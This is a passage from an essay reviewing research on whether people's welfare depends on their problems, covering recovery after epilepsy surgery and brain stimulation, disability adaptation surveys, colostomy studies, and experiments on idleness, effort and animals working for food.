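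The 2001 paper on the burden of normality classified the difficulties but didn't count them. In *The longitudinal course of adjustment after seizure surgery*, Wilson, Bladin and colleagues (2001) interviewed 90 patients repeatedly for two years after a lobectomy, and 66% reported at least some symptoms of the burden of normality. These symptoms often appeared by the third month and were still frequent in the second year. At the two-year review, patients who had been free of seizures for eighteen months, or had felt only the warning sensations called auras, were more likely to report symptoms than patients who still had more serious seizures. If there were no difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time.

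The patients with the best medical results had more of these troubles. But having one of them doesn't mean someone is worse off than before. A woman who regrets the years she lost to epilepsy is sorry that she was ill, not that she recovered, and she may feel this regret only because she can now see what she missed. Other patients had far worse problems. Baertschi and colleagues report that 21% of lobectomy patients had to go back into hospital at some point because of problems such as depression, psychosis or family breakdown.

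Other researchers tested 79 patients before epilepsy surgery and again two months and a year afterwards. Many had considerable social and psychological problems before surgery. Those who became free of seizures had improved at both follow-ups. Those who still had seizures improved at first, but after a year they had returned to their original level or fallen below it. So patients whose seizures stopped seem to have benefited more despite having more to adjust to.

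### Who struggles, and for how long

Patients can still struggle with their identity many years after surgery. *Understanding Long-Term Changes in Patient Identity 15–20 Years After Surgery* (2021) compares 39 people who had had a lobectomy with 48 people with epilepsy who had never had surgery. The researchers judged from how the lobectomy group told their stories that 29% had embraced the change in themselves, 60.5% were still struggling with it, and 10.5% had hardly engaged with it. These percentages fit 11, 23 and 4 people out of 38.

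Those three in five were not necessarily worse off for the operation, since someone can be unsure who she is and still be very glad not to have seizures. The surgery patients also showed a more developed sense of identity than the others, though this might be partly because they were older (median age 49, against 34).

Patients who embraced the change tended to have been younger when their regular seizures began. This is surprising if a problem becomes harder to lose the longer one has lived with it. Wilson told the ILAE that people whose epilepsy began in adolescence are at greater risk, perhaps because that is when people work out who they are. If both findings are right, the stage of life the illness interrupted may matter more than how many years it lasted.

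*Predicting the psychosocial outcome of epilepsy surgery* (2016), a British study, looked for warning signs before surgery using questionnaires from 77 patients at three centres, though only 30 to 34 of them, depending on the measure, answered both before and after. Patients with poor mental health and poor social lives before the operation tended to report a poor quality of life after it. So did those who believed their illness was permanent, or who thought epilepsy limited their social roles. Patients who could make the best of a bad situation generally did better.

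In these results, the patients who were coping better with epilepsy before surgery tended to do better after it. One might expect the opposite if people lose most when they have built a good life around a problem. But the results concern how well patients were doing after surgery, not how much they had lost. An anxious man may have had a poor quality of life both before and after, while a contented woman may have lost some of her contentment and still been better off than he was.

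### Better movement, but trouble at home

Doctors have reported similar difficulties after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which electrodes implanted deep in the brain deliver a current that reduces symptoms such as tremor and stiffness. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before the operation and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better, managed daily life more easily and reported a better quality of life, but their social adjustment hadn't improved. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation went back to work.

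The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't have the operation. Parkinson's disease gets worse with time, so some of the seven who didn't return to work might have stopped anyway. Some of the couples might also have quarrelled no matter how well the patient could move. The patients' own descriptions are harder to explain this way. According to Baertschi and colleagues, 66% had feelings of strangeness and 28% had trouble resuming everyday activities. In another study they cite, some patients were reluctant to give up the attention their partners had given them because they were ill.

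Baertschi and colleagues reviewed 88 articles to see whether the burden of normality model explains such difficulties. They found that patients meet the model's starting conditions, a disabling chronic illness followed by dramatic improvement, and have the kinds of trouble it describes. But few researchers had studied expectations or the sick role, the parts of the model meant to explain why some patients struggle and others don't. The ILAE overstated the findings when it reported that the review found "strong support" for the model.

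None of the studies with a control group looked at the psychological or social difficulties, such as a changed self-image or a strained marriage. The evidence for those difficulties came from studies without controls, and partly from interviews.

Epilepsy surgery can stop seizures for good, but deep brain stimulation doesn't stop Parkinson's disease from progressing. Someone with Parkinson's who gives up the role of patient may need it again within a few years, so reluctance to give it up could be prudent. The model fits these patients best in the first months or years after the operation, when the improvement is greatest.

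### Preparing people to be well

If patients struggle because nobody has prepared them for recovery, preparation should help. Doctors in Paris tested this with 19 Parkinson's patients and their spouses. They randomly assigned nine patients to seven sessions, four before the operation and three after, about the surgery, social life, work and marriage. The sessions were meant to correct unrealistic hopes and let couples talk through what might change. The other ten patients had the usual care. Two of the nine could not have surgery for medical reasons, which left seven prepared patients to compare with the ten.

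An evaluator watched recorded interviews without knowing which group each patient was in, and scored six areas of the patient's life from 1 (excellent) to 7 (very severe maladjustment). A rise of one point in any area counted as worsening in that area.

| Patients who had got worse | Prepared (7) | Usual care (10) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple relationship, after one year | 2 | 2 | .65 |
| At least one area, after one year | 2 | 8 | .058 |
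| At least one area, after two years | 1 | 8 | .015 |

The doctors had chosen the couple relationship after one year as their main outcome, and the groups hardly differed on it. The impressive result in the third row could be due to chance, because when researchers make many comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance alone. In the last two rows, patients counted as worse if they got one point worse in a single area, even if they had improved in others.

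Depression scores fell more in the prepared group. On a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 100, the typical prepared patient improved by 12.6 points after a year, and the typical patient with usual care by 2.8. The course may have helped, but the trial was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

A larger trial was less encouraging. *Parkinson's Disease and Bilateral Subthalamic Nuclei Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021) compares patients who had cognitive restructuring, a therapy that helps people question unrealistic beliefs, with others who had two interviews or no preparation. Of the 73 who enrolled, 62 completed the assessments two months before surgery and three and six months after it. Overall social adjustment didn't differ between the groups or change over time. The only sign of a benefit was in the therapy group's family life at six months.

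The result is also evidence against the idea that social adjustment usually gets worse after surgery, because even the unprepared patients showed no overall decline. But many of the difficulties in Baertschi and colleagues' review appeared late in the first year or later, after this trial had ended. The average could also have stayed level while some patients improved and others got worse.

### Other explanations

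Brain surgery can change people's moods directly. In some Parkinson's patients, the electrical current used to stimulate the brain has caused depression, excessive excitement or compulsive gambling, which doctors have generally been able to stop by adjusting the current or the medicine. Apathy is also common in the first year after surgery. All of these effects can occur in patients who don't miss being ill. Much of this appears soon after surgery, though, while difficulties with marriage and identity tend to come later.

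*Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* reports that 18–46% of patients develop new psychiatric disorders after epilepsy surgery or have old ones return or get worse. About 30% have mood or anxiety disorders in the first six months, and most of these patients recover within a year. The suicide rate after temporal lobe surgery is about fourteen times that of the general population, but people with severe epilepsy already have a higher risk, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the deaths were due to the operation. Findings are also mixed on whether becoming seizure-free changes the risk, so it is too early to blame the burden of normality for the suicides.

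Two findings suggest that the surgery's direct effects on the brain aren't the whole explanation. Wilson and colleagues followed 90 patients who had all had the same operation, and two years later those without seizures had more symptoms of the burden of normality than the rest. This isn't conclusive, because surgeons may have removed more tissue from the patients whose seizures stopped. The second finding avoids that problem because it concerns people who hadn't had brain surgery. Wilson told the ILAE that her student Natalie Genardini had found features of the burden of normality in people whose lifelong heart conditions had suddenly been corrected.

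Disappointment is another possible cause. S.B. had imagined that sight would give him far more opportunities than it did. A disappointed person may be very unhappy without having lost anything. That unhappiness matters to a welfare maximiser, but a surgeon might prevent much of it by describing the likely results accurately, rather than by leaving the patient blind. Loss and disappointment can also occur together. *Identity challenges and 'burden of normality' after DBS for severe OCD* describes a man whose obsessive-compulsive disorder almost disappeared after brain stimulation. He then had to cope with the memory of wasted years and with a normal life he had never learned to lead.

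The patients in these studies aren't typical of everyone with their condition. Doctors refuse some candidates for brain stimulation, and the Paris trial excluded people with severe psychiatric illness, who might have found recovery harder. People who agree to brain surgery usually want very much to be rid of their illness. Someone like Beth, who values her life as it is, may refuse the operation, so nobody can record what she would have lost by having it. These follow-ups may therefore underestimate the loss for people who are content with their condition. But Wilson's team used an interview designed to detect the burden of normality, so they were likely to find more of it than a general questionnaire would.

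### How many were better off

No one has counted how many of these patients were better off overall, since that would require knowing how each would have fared untreated. Trials with control groups come closest. According to Baertschi and colleagues, Parkinson's patients who had brain stimulation generally reported a better health-related quality of life than before, and than patients who didn't have it. Between 21% and 43% noted no benefit to their quality of life in the first year, but they weren't necessarily harmed, especially if their disease would otherwise have got worse. Physical health improved more than mental health, which tended to return to its earlier level in the long run. A hedonist should therefore expect a smaller lasting benefit than the improvement in movement suggests.

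Patients can also find recovery hard and still be glad of it. *Patients' experiences of life after bariatric surgery and follow-up care* reports interviews with people who had had weight-loss surgery. They described unwelcome changes as something they had to accept to get the benefits, but all of them thought surgery had been a good decision. Some of them may have come to approve of it partly because they couldn't easily undo it. Even so, the interviews suggest that a high rate of adjustment problems doesn't imply a high rate of regret.

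Overall, the evidence suggests that most patients benefited, a substantial minority gained little, and some were probably left permanently worse off, perhaps including S.B.

### The people who cared for them

These patients all lost a condition of their own. Owen is more like the spouses who cared for them, since carers too can build their lives around someone else's illness. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* warns that a cure can destabilise a relationship in which one partner depended on the other. Some relatives of Bladin's patients, no longer needed as carers, considered pursuing other interests or partners.

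Baertschi and colleagues found mixed results for the carers of Parkinson's patients. In some studies the carers were less depressed and less burdened a year after the operation, and in others their well-being improved at first and then returned to its earlier level. In one study half of them rated their well-being negatively after a year. At least some of the carers who became unhappy again did so because they feared having to resume their old role when doctors had trouble finding the right settings for the current, not because they missed it.

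## Surveys of people who live with a lasting problem

If Beth turns down the operation, no surgeon will write up her case, but she could still answer a survey. So could many other people who have an illness or disability that no one can remove. Surveys record how well such people think their lives are going, and some researchers survey the same people year after year.

### What the questions measure

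The simplest question is how satisfied people are with their lives overall, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. In another version, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on rung 10 and the worst on rung 0, and choose the rung they are on now. People answer both questions by judging their lives as a whole, so someone who is content with their life may give a high score even when they feel miserable that day. A hedonist about welfare would rather know about people's moods, and some surveys also include questions about distress.

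Health economists use a different measure, a "utility", which is a number for how good it is to live in a particular state of health. One way to measure it is the time trade-off. Suppose a researcher asks Beth to imagine she has ten years to live, and to say how many she would give up to spend the rest sighted. If she would accept nine sighted years but no fewer, her utility for blindness is 0.9. She could give that answer and also put herself on rung 8 of the ladder, because people can be satisfied with a life and still think it could be better.

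The time trade-off also leaves out what a real cure involves. In the imagined exchange, Beth has her sight without an operation or months of learning to see. Her answer would show how she compares two ways of living, but not how hard it would be for her to move from one to the other, which was much of the trouble for S.B. and Virgil.

### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. According to the interviews, quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relationships, both for people who rated it good and for people who rated it poor.

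The figure is less striking than the name suggests, because nearly half of these people did not call their quality of life good or excellent. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether the group was as satisfied as other people. It does suggest that outsiders are too gloomy, as does other research. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a study of people paralysed in all four limbs by injuries high in the spinal cord. Of these, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of the emergency staff who treated such patients thought they would do so if they had the same injury. The campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled the list to challenge the idea that severely disabled people would reasonably want to die, so it may favour encouraging results.

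Disabled people are less satisfied on average, even if outsiders overestimate the difference. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a large British survey in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. People who weren't disabled averaged 5.28. Those too disabled to work averaged 4.69 if they could still manage everyday activities such as climbing stairs, and 4.05 if they couldn't. Oswald and Powdthavee also point out that the disabled participants in a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and others were significantly less satisfied, though people often cite the study as showing that paraplegics are as happy as anyone else.

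Disability may not have caused all of this gap. Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones (2024), in *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, analysed British interviews from 1991 to 2018 that included a questionnaire scoring distress from 0 to 36. Disabled people averaged 16.2. People who later became disabled averaged 12.7 beforehand, compared with 10.4 for those who didn't become disabled, and they were also less likely to have a job. Someone looking at a single year's survey would wrongly attribute all of disabled people's extra distress to disability.

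### Following the same people for years

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty with a panel survey, in which they interview the same people repeatedly. Oswald and Powdthavee had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled. The group's average life satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years beforehand, fell to 3.7 in the year they first reported a disability, and rose to 4.1 two years later.

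With so few people, these averages are imprecise. For their main estimates, the two economists used the whole survey and a "fixed-effects" method, which in effect compares each person with himself or herself at other times. They estimated how much being disabled now lowers life satisfaction, and how much less it does so for someone who has already been disabled for three years. A moderate disability cost 0.407 points at first. After three years, the effect was:

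−0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196

About half of the loss had gone. For severe disability, the loss shrank from 0.600 points to 0.406, a recovery of about a third.

The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British and German surveys and concluded in 2007 that people hardly adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee couldn't fully explain the disagreement, but they suspected it came from his statistical method, which was closer to what economists call "random effects" and also used differences between people. When they tried random effects on their own data, the recovery disappeared, and the loss from a moderate disability grew over three years from about 0.6 points to nearly 0.8.

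Dickson and colleagues give a reason to prefer the fixed-effects result. In their data, people whose disability would last a long time were already more distressed before it began than people whose disability would be short. Anyone who compares the two groups may therefore mistake this earlier distress for an effect of the disability's length. When the researchers compared people with themselves, distress was 3.4 points higher in the first year of a disability, 2.3 points higher in the second and 1.7 points higher in the third, with no clear effect after that. When they compared different people, distress was still 3.9 points higher in the eighth year. But disabled people's unadjusted average distress never returned to its earlier level, so we can't say that the recovery was complete.

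The choice of method can't explain everything, either. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues, 2018) also compared the same people at different times, using thirteen years of Australian interviews. People who reported a disability in only one year recovered quickly and completely. Those whose disability was severe and chronic showed little sign of recovery even after ten years. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) found a similar split in more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have trouble with basic daily activities. On average, those whose trouble was short-lived returned to their earlier level of well-being, while those with lasting trouble adapted much less. Most people probably regain some of the well-being they lose, and people with severe disabilities probably regain the least.

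Some of this recovery might be only a change in how people use the scale. A man may rate his life a 7 and mean a 7 for someone in his condition. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that disabled people go on giving lower ratings than before they were disabled, which they wouldn't do if they had completely reset their standards. But they could have partly reset them. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel 2023) provides a better reply. It followed 9,543 people in Britain after the onset of a long-standing illness or disability, and their satisfaction with life recovered more than their ratings of their own health. So they hadn't lowered their standards for everything, though they may have lowered them for what counts as a good life.

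Beth fits none of these panels very well. She has been blind since infancy, so she has no sighted adult life to compare with her present one.

### When a disability ends

Many people in panel surveys stop being disabled, though often only for a time. In the British interviews that Dickson and colleagues analysed, people who reported a disability one year reported one again at the next interview only 57% of the time. Among the Australians, about 21% switched at least twice between being disabled and not. Only about 2% were disabled at first and later consistently reported that they no longer were. Jones and colleagues found that people who consistently reported having recovered became more likely to have a job, but their life satisfaction didn't rise significantly. *I'm afraid I have bad news for you* (2013) reports a similar asymmetry in about 100,000 British survey responses. Well-being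 fell sharply when people's health got worse and rose only weakly when it improved.

This is the survey evidence closest to Beth's question, because it concerns people who lost a problem. We would expect gains this small if some people were much better off without their disability and others, like S.B., were worse off. But adaptation could also explain them. Suppose a man's satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 when he becomes disabled and climbs back to 6.5 as he adapts. If he then recovers, he has only half a point left to regain, so recovery does him little good on this measure, but no harm. The Australian group was also so small that a modest gain could have gone undetected. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to report how many people's ratings fell after recovery and by how much, not just the average.

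### Waiting for a problem to end

In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) studied patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, in which a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation later and restore normal bowel function. The researchers suspected that patients who expected a reversal would find it harder to get used to the bag.

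They contacted 107 patients at a hospital in Michigan. Of the 74 who returned the first questionnaire, 41 said their colostomy was reversible, 30 said it was permanent, and three didn't know. The patients answered questions one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

| | Permanent, one week | Permanent, six months | Reversible, one week | Reversible, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
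| Ladder (0–10), all who answered | 5.57 | 6.89 | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Ladder, only those who answered both times | 5.32 | 6.89 | 5.50 | 5.29 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), all who answered | 4.06 | 4.52 | 4.44 | 3.95 |

The permanent group became happier with their lives. The reversible group became less happy, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the groups was probably not due to chance. Both groups were equally troubled by leaks and other symptoms, and both became more troubled over time, so the permanent group wasn't happier just because they had an easier time with the bag.

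Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. People may put off the pain of accepting a loss while they might still avoid it. They may also think that getting used to something temporary is a waste of effort, or keep comparing their present life with the one they hope to get back.

The patients weren't randomly assigned to their groups. Whether a colostomy is reversible depends mostly on anatomy, but 18 of the 30 patients in the permanent group had had cancer, compared with 7 of the 41 in the reversible group. A cancer patient might well become happier as the months pass and the disease doesn't return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but only 33 patients gave both the first and the last reading, 19 with permanent colostomies and 14 with reversible ones, so the adjustment is rough.

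The 14 patients left in the reversible group at six months were all still waiting for a reversal. Thirteen patients had reported by then that their colostomy had already been reversed, and the researchers excluded all ratings given after a reversal. Some of the 14 may therefore have been disappointed by a delay as well as distracted by hope.

Because of that omission, the study tests only the effect of expecting a problem to end. It gives no reason to think that patients were worse off after surgeons restored their bowels, and Smith and colleagues don't suggest giving a permanent colostomy to anyone who could have a temporary one. If the result holds up, it should affect what doctors promise patients. Suppose the surgeon told Beth that an operation might become possible in ten years. She could spend those years less content with her life than if he had said nothing, and if the operation never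 came, she would have lost that contentment without getting anything in return.

### Memory or adaptation

*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed, along with 567 members of the public. All of them used the time trade-off to value life with a colostomy. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, and about the same value as the public, most of whom had presumably never had one.

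One group seems to be mistaken. The researchers suspect the former patients, who may have forgotten what their days were like and guessed from their belief that a colostomy must be dreadful. A sceptic could instead suspect that the current patients have talked themselves into liking what they can't change. But their satisfaction would still be real and their ratings would describe it correctly, though whether satisfaction of that kind should count is a separate question.

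*Happily Hopeless* suggests that both groups may instead have been right. All the former patients must have had reversible colostomies, and people with these seem to adapt less, so the former patients' months with the bag may have been worse than the current patients' lives are. To find out, researchers would need ratings from the same people before and after a reversal.

There is some direct evidence that memory is at fault in cases like this. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, asked new colostomy patients to rate their well-being just after they left hospital and to predict what it would be a month later. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients expected to gain about ten points and gained about four. Afterwards, they remembered having gained about nine, so they seem to have trusted their expectation over their experience. But the study isn't independent confirmation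 of the earlier one, since its patients appear to be largely the same as those in *Happily Hopeless*. Both teams contacted 107 people at the same hospital and excluded 11 of them.

If former patients do misremember, asking them how much they gained from a cure will give too high a figure. It is safer to ask people how they are, once before the cure and once after it, and calculate the difference.

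### Expecting too much

Healthy people generally underestimate how well they would adapt to a disability, but Peeters and colleagues found that people who had just become disabled overestimated it. Besides the colostomy patients, they studied people who had lost a limb, 37 of whom completed both surveys without needing another amputation. About six weeks after surgery, these patients' well-being averaged 56 out of 100. They expected it to reach 63 within three months, but it stayed at 56. They expected their general health to rise from 41 to 50, but it fell to 35.

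These patients may have done most of their adapting before the first survey and then assumed the improvement would continue. Many amputees also have diabetes or vascular disease, so their health can get worse while the wound heals. Three months is also a short time compared with the years the panel surveys cover.

People can also expect too much from getting rid of a problem. Peeters and colleagues cite a study in which patients waiting for a kidney transplant expected their well-being to improve more than it did. S.B. had been just as hopeful about sight. If overestimates like these are common, a patient's eagerness for a cure is a poor measure of how much good it will do. The transplant patients may still have been right to expect some benefit.

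### Asking people whether they want a cure

A satisfaction rating, high or low, doesn't show whether someone's welfare depends on a problem, because it covers only their life with the problem and not the life they would have without it. Beth, who is blind and puts her life on rung 8, might be on rung 9 with sight, or on rung 6. A man who puts his life with epilepsy on rung 3 might drop to rung 2 without it if his marriage then ended.

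In a time trade-off, respondents do compare life with the problem to life without it. A current colostomy patient who wouldn't give up a month of life to be rid of the bag is saying, in effect, that a cure is worth nothing to him. But the method is a poor test of dependence, because respondents are usually asked how much of their life they would give up for better health. Someone who would give up time to keep his condition can only answer "none", so he gets the same score as someone who doesn't care either way.

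A researcher could ask disabled, deaf or autistic people whether they would accept a cure, as Peter Singer did with his miracle drug, which had no side effects. But the answers would depend heavily on the wording, and a single percentage who said yes would hide differences between the people who answered. A deaf woman might take such a drug only if she were sure of keeping her place among friends who sign. An autistic man might want to lose his panic in noisy shops but keep his ability to concentrate for hours, and a question about a cure for autism would force him to accept or refuse both changes together. Someone disabled from birth could also answer differently about a cure now and a cure in infancy, as Terlazzo's argument about adaptation would lead us to expect.

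Even a carefully worded refusal shows what a person wants, but not always how well they would fare if the problem were solved. For a desire theorist who has ruled out mistakes and fear as reasons for the refusal, what the person wants may be most of what matters. A hedonist would treat Beth's refusal as a forecast of how much she would enjoy being sighted, and the transplant patients show how wrong such forecasts can be.

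## Experiments on effort, idleness and challenge

Surveys and clinical records concern particular problems, such as blindness or epilepsy. Experimenters can test whether people need something to work on, whatever it is, which is the most general form of dependence on a problem.

### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, studied how students spent a fifteen-minute gap between two surveys. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013), the students set aside their belongings and filled in the first survey. They could then hand it in just outside the room and wait, or deliver it to a place that took twelve to fifteen minutes to walk to and back. They got some chocolate either way.

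When both places offered the same chocolate, only 32% of the students walked. When one offered milk chocolate and the other dark, 59% did. *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that both kinds were equally popular and that the researchers varied which was further away, so a general preference for one kind doesn't explain the difference. Many students seem to have wanted an excuse to walk and accepted a very weak one.

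Afterwards, the students who walked said they had felt happier during the fifteen minutes than those who waited. But cheerful people may have been more likely to choose the walk, so in another experiment the researchers told each student where to go and offered the same chocolate at both places. The students sent on the walk were happier than those kept waiting, and happier than the students who had chosen to wait in the earlier experiment.

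A walk may cheer people up because it offers exercise and a change of scene, not because it gives them a task. Jarrett describes a version that avoids this problem, in which students could sit still for fifteen minutes or take a bracelet apart and put it back together. Most sat still if they had to rebuild the same bracelet, but they tended to choose the task if they could make a different, equally attractive bracelet. Those who kept busy again reported being happier, but they had chosen to be busy, and happier students may have been more likely to make that choice.

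These experiments compare having something to do with having nothing to do. The students who waited had put their belongings aside, so they couldn't read a novel or ring a friend, as most people with fifteen free minutes would. There is also some doubt about the ratings. The World Database of Happiness excludes the study on the grounds that it used "no valid measure of happiness". A question about the last fifteen minutes may still be a fair measure of how pleasant they were, but it doesn't measure how well someone's life is going.

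Improbable Research's *The Need for Justifiable Busyness [study]* (2021) quotes the researchers' claim that Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, was better off than he would have been doing nothing for ever. Jarrett reports their suggestion that an employer could make an idle housekeeper happier by letting in some mice for her to clear up after. But she would probably be even happier with an afternoon off and somewhere to go. Even if pointless work is better for someone than idleness, that is no reason to prefer it to useful work.

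The students' predictions are more relevant to Owen. When the researchers described the choice to another group, most correctly guessed that walking would make them happier. So people may know what would do them good and still not do it, because they lack a reason to start. After the eradication, Owen might sit at home even though he knows he would enjoy teaching. A request from a school could be reason enough to go. He might benefit even if someone had to push him a little, since the students who had no choice about walking also benefited.

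Idleness can also be unpleasant when it lasts for months. *What to do when there is nothing to do?* includes interviews with people who have too little to do at work. A consultant sometimes had nothing to do for seven hours a day, and felt ashamed when his manager asked about his progress. A customer service assistant had already left one job because of the idleness, and in her new one she might get three phone calls in eight hours. But the consultant was ashamed because he thought his manager expected him to produce something, so a retired man might not mind the same empty hours.

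### Effort as a cost and as a benefit

People often avoid work, which is puzzling if they like to be busy. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments in which people preferred the less demanding of two mental tasks, even when both took the same time and mistakes were equally likely. In another study, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort.

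Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that effort is a drawback but can also make its product more valuable to the person who made it, and that people sometimes value the effort itself. Some climb mountains or run ultra-marathons precisely because these are hard. They may enjoy the effort in anticipation, while they make it or just afterwards. These claims are consistent, since a climber can be miserable on the way up and delighted at the top. A hedonist would have to add up both the misery and the delight.

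Some people who appear to seek out effort may find the task easier than others do. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose between an easy task and a harder one. They strongly preferred the easy one, but a minority sometimes chose the harder one, especially for a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed people down helped predict who would choose it.

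In the number-sorting task in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept making an effort even when it earned them no extra money. Asked why, they said that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to lose practice, or that they didn't want to sit doing nothing until the next round. None of these reasons is a wish for difficulty for its own sake. Psychologists also can't yet explain the other half of the paradox, which is why mental effort feels costly (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026, *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*).

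### Building the box oneself

The best-known experiments on how effort makes people value what they produce used flat-pack furniture and toys. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) randomly assigned 52 students either to assemble a plain black storage box or to inspect an assembled one. Each student then bid for the box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that price bought the box at that price, so nobody gained by bidding less than they thought it was worth. The builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The builders also liked their boxes more, rating them 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the others.

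In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents on average for their own origami, but other people would pay only 5 cents for it. Other people bid 27 cents for origami by experts, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued skilled work.

Norton and colleagues then tested whether effort was enough by itself. They gave pairs of students small Lego sets. Some got their sets ready-made, some built them, and some built them and then took them apart. Each student then bid for their own set and their partner's.

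| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own set. In a final experiment, students who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. The second group could easily have finished the box at home, so its usefulness can't explain the difference.

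If campaigns are like the storage boxes in the experiment, Owen will value his work most if he finishes it. A vaccine from elsewhere would prevent that, as it was prevented for participants who had to stop two steps before the end. An official who released the parasite again to keep Owen busy would be undoing his work, like the experimenters who took the Lego apart.

Later research supports the basic result but suggests that the effect is smaller. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found the effect again and concluded that it occurs partly because making a product leads people to feel that it is theirs. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies and found that people who had made or customised a product valued it more than others did, by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. Researchers seem to have left some weak results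 unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 0.38. If valuations follow a bell curve, the corrected figure means that the average maker would value the product more than about 65% of non-makers would.

But valuing a box more doesn't mean one's life is going better. The higher valuation could be a mistake, and an expensive one for a homeowner who wrongly thinks his brick path has raised the price of his house. Mood and enjoyment are closer to welfare, and Pelled found that these improved too, but only four studies had measured them.

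People may also talk themselves into valuing what they have worked for. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These women rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had an easier initiation or none. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I suffered for this" and "this is worthless". In *When replication fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss how they failed to reproduce the result of one of the main kinds of dissonance experiment, though they agree that this doesn't disprove the theory. If the explanation is right, Owen may overrate the campaign because he put so much effort into it, but a hedonist would still count his satisfaction with it towards his welfare.

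Owen worked mainly for other people, which may matter. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that effort made people value a reward more once they had earned it for themselves, but less when it was for somebody else, even after the work was over. The researchers suspect that people saw it as unfair to work hard for someone else's large gain, and suggest testing whether the result changes when the other person is a friend or relative. After twenty-eight years in the villages, Owen may think of many patients as friends, so the result might not apply to him.

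### Animals that work for their food

People may say they enjoyed a task because they think they ought to have, but animals can't be trying to make that impression. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats would work for food even when the same food was available free beside them, which biologists call contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists more than twenty kinds of animal in which researchers have since reported it, including pigs, giraffes, chimpanzees, crows and Siamese fighting fish. This contradicts the theory that animals try to get the most food for the least effort, as *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* points out.

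The leading explanation is that the animals are looking for information. In the wild a food source can run out, so an animal that knows about others has an advantage. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites a test of this with Mongolian gerbils. The gerbils preferred hard-to-reach food when the food was hidden, but took the easier food when they could see both. This suggests that they wanted to find out what was there and put up with the difficulty to do so.

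*Food Grinding Behavior* reports that animals do less contrafreeloading when they have been short of food. They seem to work for food most readily when they don't urgently need it, which is some evidence against the idea that deprivation makes the work worthwhile.

Not all animals prefer to work for food. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that pet dogs were willing to work for food but didn't prefer to, and Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) found that domestic cats prefer freely available food. Pets may have less use for information about unpredictable food because they don't have to search for it. Laboratory rats don't have to either, so this can't be the whole explanation unless what matters is how each species lived in the past.

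### Puzzles for captive animals

Zoos and farms solve most of the problems that wild animals face by providing food and shelter and keeping predators away, but the animals may then be bored. *Is boredom an animal welfare concern?* argues that boredom is probably unpleasant for animals and may lead to self-injury or something like depression. It suggests a suitable mental challenge as one remedy.

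In one trial, captive maned wolves could eat from a tray in one part of their enclosure or search for food scattered among the plants elsewhere. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, the wolves spent more time searching for the scattered food and got half of their diet that way. In another trial, grizzly bears spent some of their time getting food out of ice blocks and boxes even though free food was available. These results show that the animals were willing to work for food, but not that the work made them healthier or calmer. Testing that would require measures such as stress hormones or how often the animals paced.

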